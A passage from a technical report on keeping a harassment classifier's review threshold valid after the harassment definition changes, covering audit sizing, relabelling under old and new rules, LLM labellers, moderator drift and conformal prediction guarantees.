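The smallest fall in the table is expensive to detect but needs no response, since a group whose predictions are right 91% of the time is still worth automating. At 88%, each automatic decision costs $0.40 more than a review. On the simulated day, about 1,480 "not harassment" predictions have a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, so missing a fall to 88% in that group would waste about $590 a day. Auditing all four groups once a week takes 772 labels and costs about $220 a day.

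The formula treats the old accuracy as known. If the platform has to measure it as well, it needs about 425 labels from before the change and 425 from after, so it is best to start auditing before the first rule change.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Testing four groups every week at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms a year. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often the auditors check them. The auditors can therefore check the result after every label and stop once the interval is narrow enough.

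#### Dividing the labels between groups

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested how to divide a fixed number of labels between confidence bands. They estimate overall accuracy by multiplying each band's measured accuracy by its share of all cases and adding the results. The method doesn't require calibrated confidence, because the confidence only sorts cases into bands. They simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's exam answers, 80.5% of which were correct. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every band got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when larger bands got more.

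That advice suits an estimate of overall accuracy. A review threshold depends on accuracy in particular groups, so the platform needs enough labels in every group, including those with little traffic. It can still report overall accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of traffic.

The sample doesn't have to be uniform within a group either. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, draws more of the cases likely to be informative, then corrects for their higher chance of selection. Pinterest similarly draws more content with many views and a high risk score, which raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

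#### Can a language model do the labelling?

Pinterest uses language models to label its daily samples, which contain 10,000 to 100,000 items for three representative policies. Samples of that size let it detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% between one week and another. People check a random part of each sample, and the models must also pass tests on items labelled by policy experts. Dobi and colleagues estimate that this costs about 95% less than human labelling.

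Choi and colleagues are less optimistic about replacing human auditors. Suppose a model acting as judge accepts 95% of right decisions but also 60% of wrong ones. When the classifier's accuracy falls from 93% to 88%, the share of decisions the judge accepts falls only from 92.6% to 90.8%. If q is that share, s the share of right decisions it accepts and α the share of wrong ones, the classifier's true accuracy is

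(q − α) / (s − α).

A small difference between s and α magnifies every error in the three measurements, and measuring s and α also takes human labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs. Only 6 of the pairs needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit by people on text questions, and none did on questions with images.

Both results can be right, because Pinterest measures something rare and needs far more labels than people could supply. But false positives are especially harmful when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags another 0.1%, about half of its flags are wrong. Pinterest corrects its estimate with the same formula once false positives are no longer negligible.

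A rule change creates a further problem for a judge, because s and α were accurate only under the old rule. The messaging platform should have people assign the few hundred audit labels that a review threshold depends on.

### Responding to an announced change

The platform can prepare by recording the rule version, date and reviewer with every label. Without the version, a developer who later combines a year of labels will train the classifier on contradictory examples. Pinterest keeps versions of its policies and prompts, and periodically relabels older samples so that figures from before and after a change are comparable. The experts' reference sets also need new labels. Otherwise, a model that follows the new rule correctly will appear to have become worse.

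#### Relabelling the same messages under both rules

Suppose the platform draws 300 automatic "not harassment" decisions, 100 from each of three confidence bands with about equal traffic. A panel labels every message under both the old rule and the new one. Of the 300 decisions, 283 were right under the old rule and 268 are right under the new one. Since the new rule only widens the definition, the difference is 15 decisions that were right and are now wrong.

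The share of right decisions that became wrong is a = 15/283 = 0.053. The break-even formula from the previous section gives a new threshold for "not harassment" of 0.90/(1 − 0.053) = 0.95.

But 15 reversals are too few to set the threshold precisely. A 95% interval for a (by Wilson's method, which works well for small shares) runs from 0.032 to 0.086, so the right threshold could be anywhere between 0.93 and 0.98. With four times as many messages and the same share of reversals, that range would shrink to about 0.94–0.97.

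The platform doesn't have to wait for that. In the previous section's example, reviewing every "not harassment" prediction cost about $300 a day more than the best threshold, while keeping the old threshold cost $700 more. When in doubt, the platform should start with a threshold at the higher end and lower it as labels come in.

Using the same messages for both rules makes the estimate more precise. The measured fall of 5 points has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With separate samples of 300 for each rule, the standard error would be 2.2 points, because one sample might happen to contain harder messages.

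As in Pinterest's relabelling, some reversals will occur only because someone read the case a second time. A 5% rate would produce about 14 such reversals among the 283 right decisions. A senior reviewer should therefore check each reversal and identify the new wording that caused it. Checking 15 reversals takes very little time.

#### What to review in the meantime

Until the results are in, the safest policy is to send every message in an affected category to a moderator. If the platform can't tell which messages are affected, that means reviewing every "not harassment" prediction, which adds about 2,400 reviews a day. If each moderator reviews 200 messages a day, the platform would need 12 more moderators.

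When a definition changes, a search can narrow down which past cases to relabel. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that labels a post by a vote among similar past cases, or sends it to a person if no past case is similar enough. When the policy changes, staff collect examples of what the new wording covers, then search the stored cases by keyword and by closeness in meaning to those examples. Moderators then relabel the cases that the change affects.

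The messaging platform could use the same method on incoming traffic. It could send messages about hair, weight or clothes to human reviewers, whatever the classifier's confidence, and continue to classify messages like "See you at practice tonight" automatically. It should still audit the messages that the search leaves out, because mockery doesn't always contain an obvious keyword.

#### Moving the threshold, recalibrating or retraining

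The platform's next step depends on how many reversals there are and which bands they fall in. The table shows two ways the same 15 reversals could be distributed, with 100 messages in each band.

| Old confidence | Right, old rule | Right, new rule: reversals spread evenly | Right, new rule: reversals mostly at high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–0.93 | 91 | 86 | 90 |
| 0.93–0.96 | 95 | 90 | 93 |
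| 0.96–1.00 | 97 | 92 | 85 |

If the reversals are spread evenly, accuracy still rises with confidence, and a threshold of about 0.95 separates the decisions worth automating from the rest. If they are mostly at high confidence, an automatic decision costs $3.00 in the top band and $1.40 in the middle one, so raising the threshold would send the wrong messages to review. The sample is large enough to tell these patterns apart, since evenly spread reversals would very rarely produce 12 among 97 correct decisions in the top band and 3 among 186 elsewhere.

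| What the relabelled sample shows | Response | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy still rises with confidence, and the review cost is stable | Move the threshold for the affected label | About 300 |
| Accuracy still rises with confidence, but the review cost changes often | Recalibrate on labels made under the new rule | Several hundred for each predicted label, mostly near the threshold |
| Accuracy falls at high confidence, or a is above c | Review the affected messages and retrain | Often thousands |

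Moving the threshold and recalibrating can lead to the same decisions today. But after recalibration, a confidence of 0.90 means 90% again, so the platform can adjust its threshold to the length of the queue as before. Neither method can separate the hairdresser joke from a harmless message that also scored 0.96.

Retraining can be worthwhile even when a higher threshold would work. In the previous section's example, the best threshold still left the platform about $1,800 a day worse off than before the definition changed. If 5,000 new labels at $2 each restored the classifier's old performance, the platform would recover their $10,000 cost in six days.

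Lu and colleagues' experiment suggests how much recall can fall if a classifier isn't updated after a definition change. They took 50,000 posts with four levels of risk and introduced exemptions, such as one for factual statements about one individual. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A fine-tuned model's recall, averaged over the four levels, fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, while the case library's fell only from 83.9% to 82.8% after staff updated it.

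This doesn't show that a case library beats retraining, because Lu and colleagues don't report whether they retrained the fine-tuned model. They probably didn't, since a model that keeps predicting the old labels after a fifth of them change should drop from 77% to between 63% and 66%, which is what they found.

Their quality check may also be too loose for a system with a review threshold. They admit a batch of new cases to the library if sampled labels agree with a reviewer's at least 95% of the time. That allows an error rate of 5%, which is as large as the whole effect of the widened rule in the messaging example.

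#### Which messages to label for retraining

Retraining on a random sample of cases may work better than retraining on the review queue, even though the queue's labels already exist. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*. Every week for two years, they used newly labelled data to retrain a classifier that identifies 21 kinds of household device from network traffic. The average F1 score was 0.897 when they labelled a random 0.1% of each week's traffic, and 0.885 when they labelled the same amount but chose the cases the classifier was least confident about.

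They also tried labelling only the cases that a drift detector flagged. The average F1 score was 0.917 with 2.66% of the traffic labelled, but the detector kept missing some of the new behaviour. Random sampling reached 0.965 but used almost four times as many labels, so this comparison is less informative than the one at 0.1%.

The detector was more useful for deciding how much to label. Labelling more in weeks with more drift gave 0.893 with about 17% fewer labels than the full 0.1% budget. This worked because the devices' traffic had changed, which a detector that monitors inputs can pick up. It wouldn't work for a rewritten rule, which changes the labels but not the inputs. The messaging platform should instead label more after each announced change and whenever an audit finds that accuracy has fallen.

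### When nobody announces the change

Moderators' standards can also drift even when the written definition stays the same, as the studies in the previous section suggest. An audit alone can't reveal this drift, because the same moderators label the audit sample. If their labels increasingly disagree with the classifier's, the classifier will appear to have become worse.

The platform solves this problem by mixing control items into the moderators' normal work. These are messages whose correct label a panel has already settled. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from Bloomberg, calls them "gold tasks" and lists them alongside double-blind validation and random checks of individual annotators.

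Suppose moderators normally give the panel's label to 95% of control items. By the formula for audits, the platform needs 150 answers to detect a fall to 90%. With 20 control items a day, at a cost of $40, it would collect these in eight working days. It should use many different messages, because 150 answers to the same ten messages show little about the rest of the rule. It should replace the messages regularly so that moderators don't recognise them.

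Having two moderators label the same messages shows whether the team is splitting into stricter and more lenient readings, but does not reveal a shift that everyone shares. The platform therefore also needs a measure of shared shifts, with both measures plotted week by week.

| Agreement with the panel on control items | Agreement between moderators | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| falls | stays the same | the whole team has changed its standard |
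| falls | falls | unclear wording, new staff or careless work |
| stays the same | stays the same | if audits still find more errors, the traffic has changed |

If the whole team has changed its standard, someone has to decide whether the written rule or the moderators' reading is right. If the written rule is right, the platform should retrain the moderators and use the dates on the labels to find and correct those made since the drift began. If the moderators' reading is better, the platform should publish a new version of the rule that adopts it and treat the revision as an announced change.

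Pinterest looks for such ambiguities in its measurements. When the same widely viewed item keeps turning up as a violation, policy experts decide whether it is a gap in the policy, a new kind of threat or a labelling mistake. Dobi and colleagues write that day-to-day changes in their figures often come more from how labellers interpret the policy and from shifts in topic than from sampling error. In those cases, a larger sample does not make the estimate more trustworthy.

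### What conformal methods can guarantee

The conformal prediction method in the section on reviewers sends a message to a person whenever the message's set of possible labels contains both labels. The guarantee that 95% of the sets contain the correct label holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, as long as the labelled cases and the new ones are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that shuffling the cases together would not change their joint distribution.

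A definition change breaks this condition. The messages are still exchangeable, but the pairs of message and correct label are not, because the old pairs follow the old rule. The classifier gives the hairdresser joke a 0.04 probability of harassment, which is below the cut-off of 0.14 from the earlier example. The set contains only "not harassment", so the system labels the message itself and gets it wrong.

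If the new rule makes 5.4% of the correct "not harassment" decisions wrong and changes nothing else, it adds about 167 errors to the 500 the conformal system already made on the simulated day. Conformal coverage, the share of messages whose prediction set contains the correct label, falls from 95% to 93.3%, and selective risk rises from 7.5% to 10%.

After an announced definition change, the calibration messages need to be relabeled under the new rule and the cut-off recomputed from them. They have to come from all traffic, including messages that now go to review. With 300 calibration messages, the true coverage will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of the target.

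#### Online versions and their price in labels

Online conformal prediction adjusts the threshold as labels arrive. It generally makes the prediction sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. It doesn't need exchangeable data, so its guarantee can still hold after a label definition changes, but *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most methods assume the correct label arrives at every step. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) relaxes this assumption, allowing labels to arrive only some of the time.

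*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the platform's situation. Its system either outputs a set of labels or requests the correct label, and it gets no feedback on whether the sets it outputs are right. It makes these requests at random, with the same probability for every message. Each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that message, so the system can favour the ones that would have done well.

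Over T messages, the method asks for about T^(2/3) labels. Skalse and colleagues' bound implies an average coverage of at least

β − (1 + 2√(ln k)) / T^(1/3),

where β is a target that the user sets and k is the number of candidate thresholds. The table works this out for the platform with β = 0.95 and 11 candidates.

| Period | Labels a day | Cost a day | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 464 | $928 | 76% |
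| 100 days | 100 | $200 | 91% |
| 1 year | 65 | $130 | 92% |

These are worst-case figures. Skalse and colleagues find that actual coverage can be higher. Over 100 days, the price is close to that of the weekly audit.

But the guarantee applies to the average over the whole period, so a rule change on day 90 could lead to ten bad days without violating it. It also covers both predicted labels together, so improved accuracy on "harassment" predictions could offset worse accuracy on "not harassment" predictions. To prevent this, the platform would have to run the method separately for each predicted label, which requires more labeled cases.

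After an announced change, relabelling 300 messages gives a usable threshold much sooner than an online method does. An online method is more useful against slow, unannounced drift, provided that the standards of the people who label cases for it haven't drifted too.
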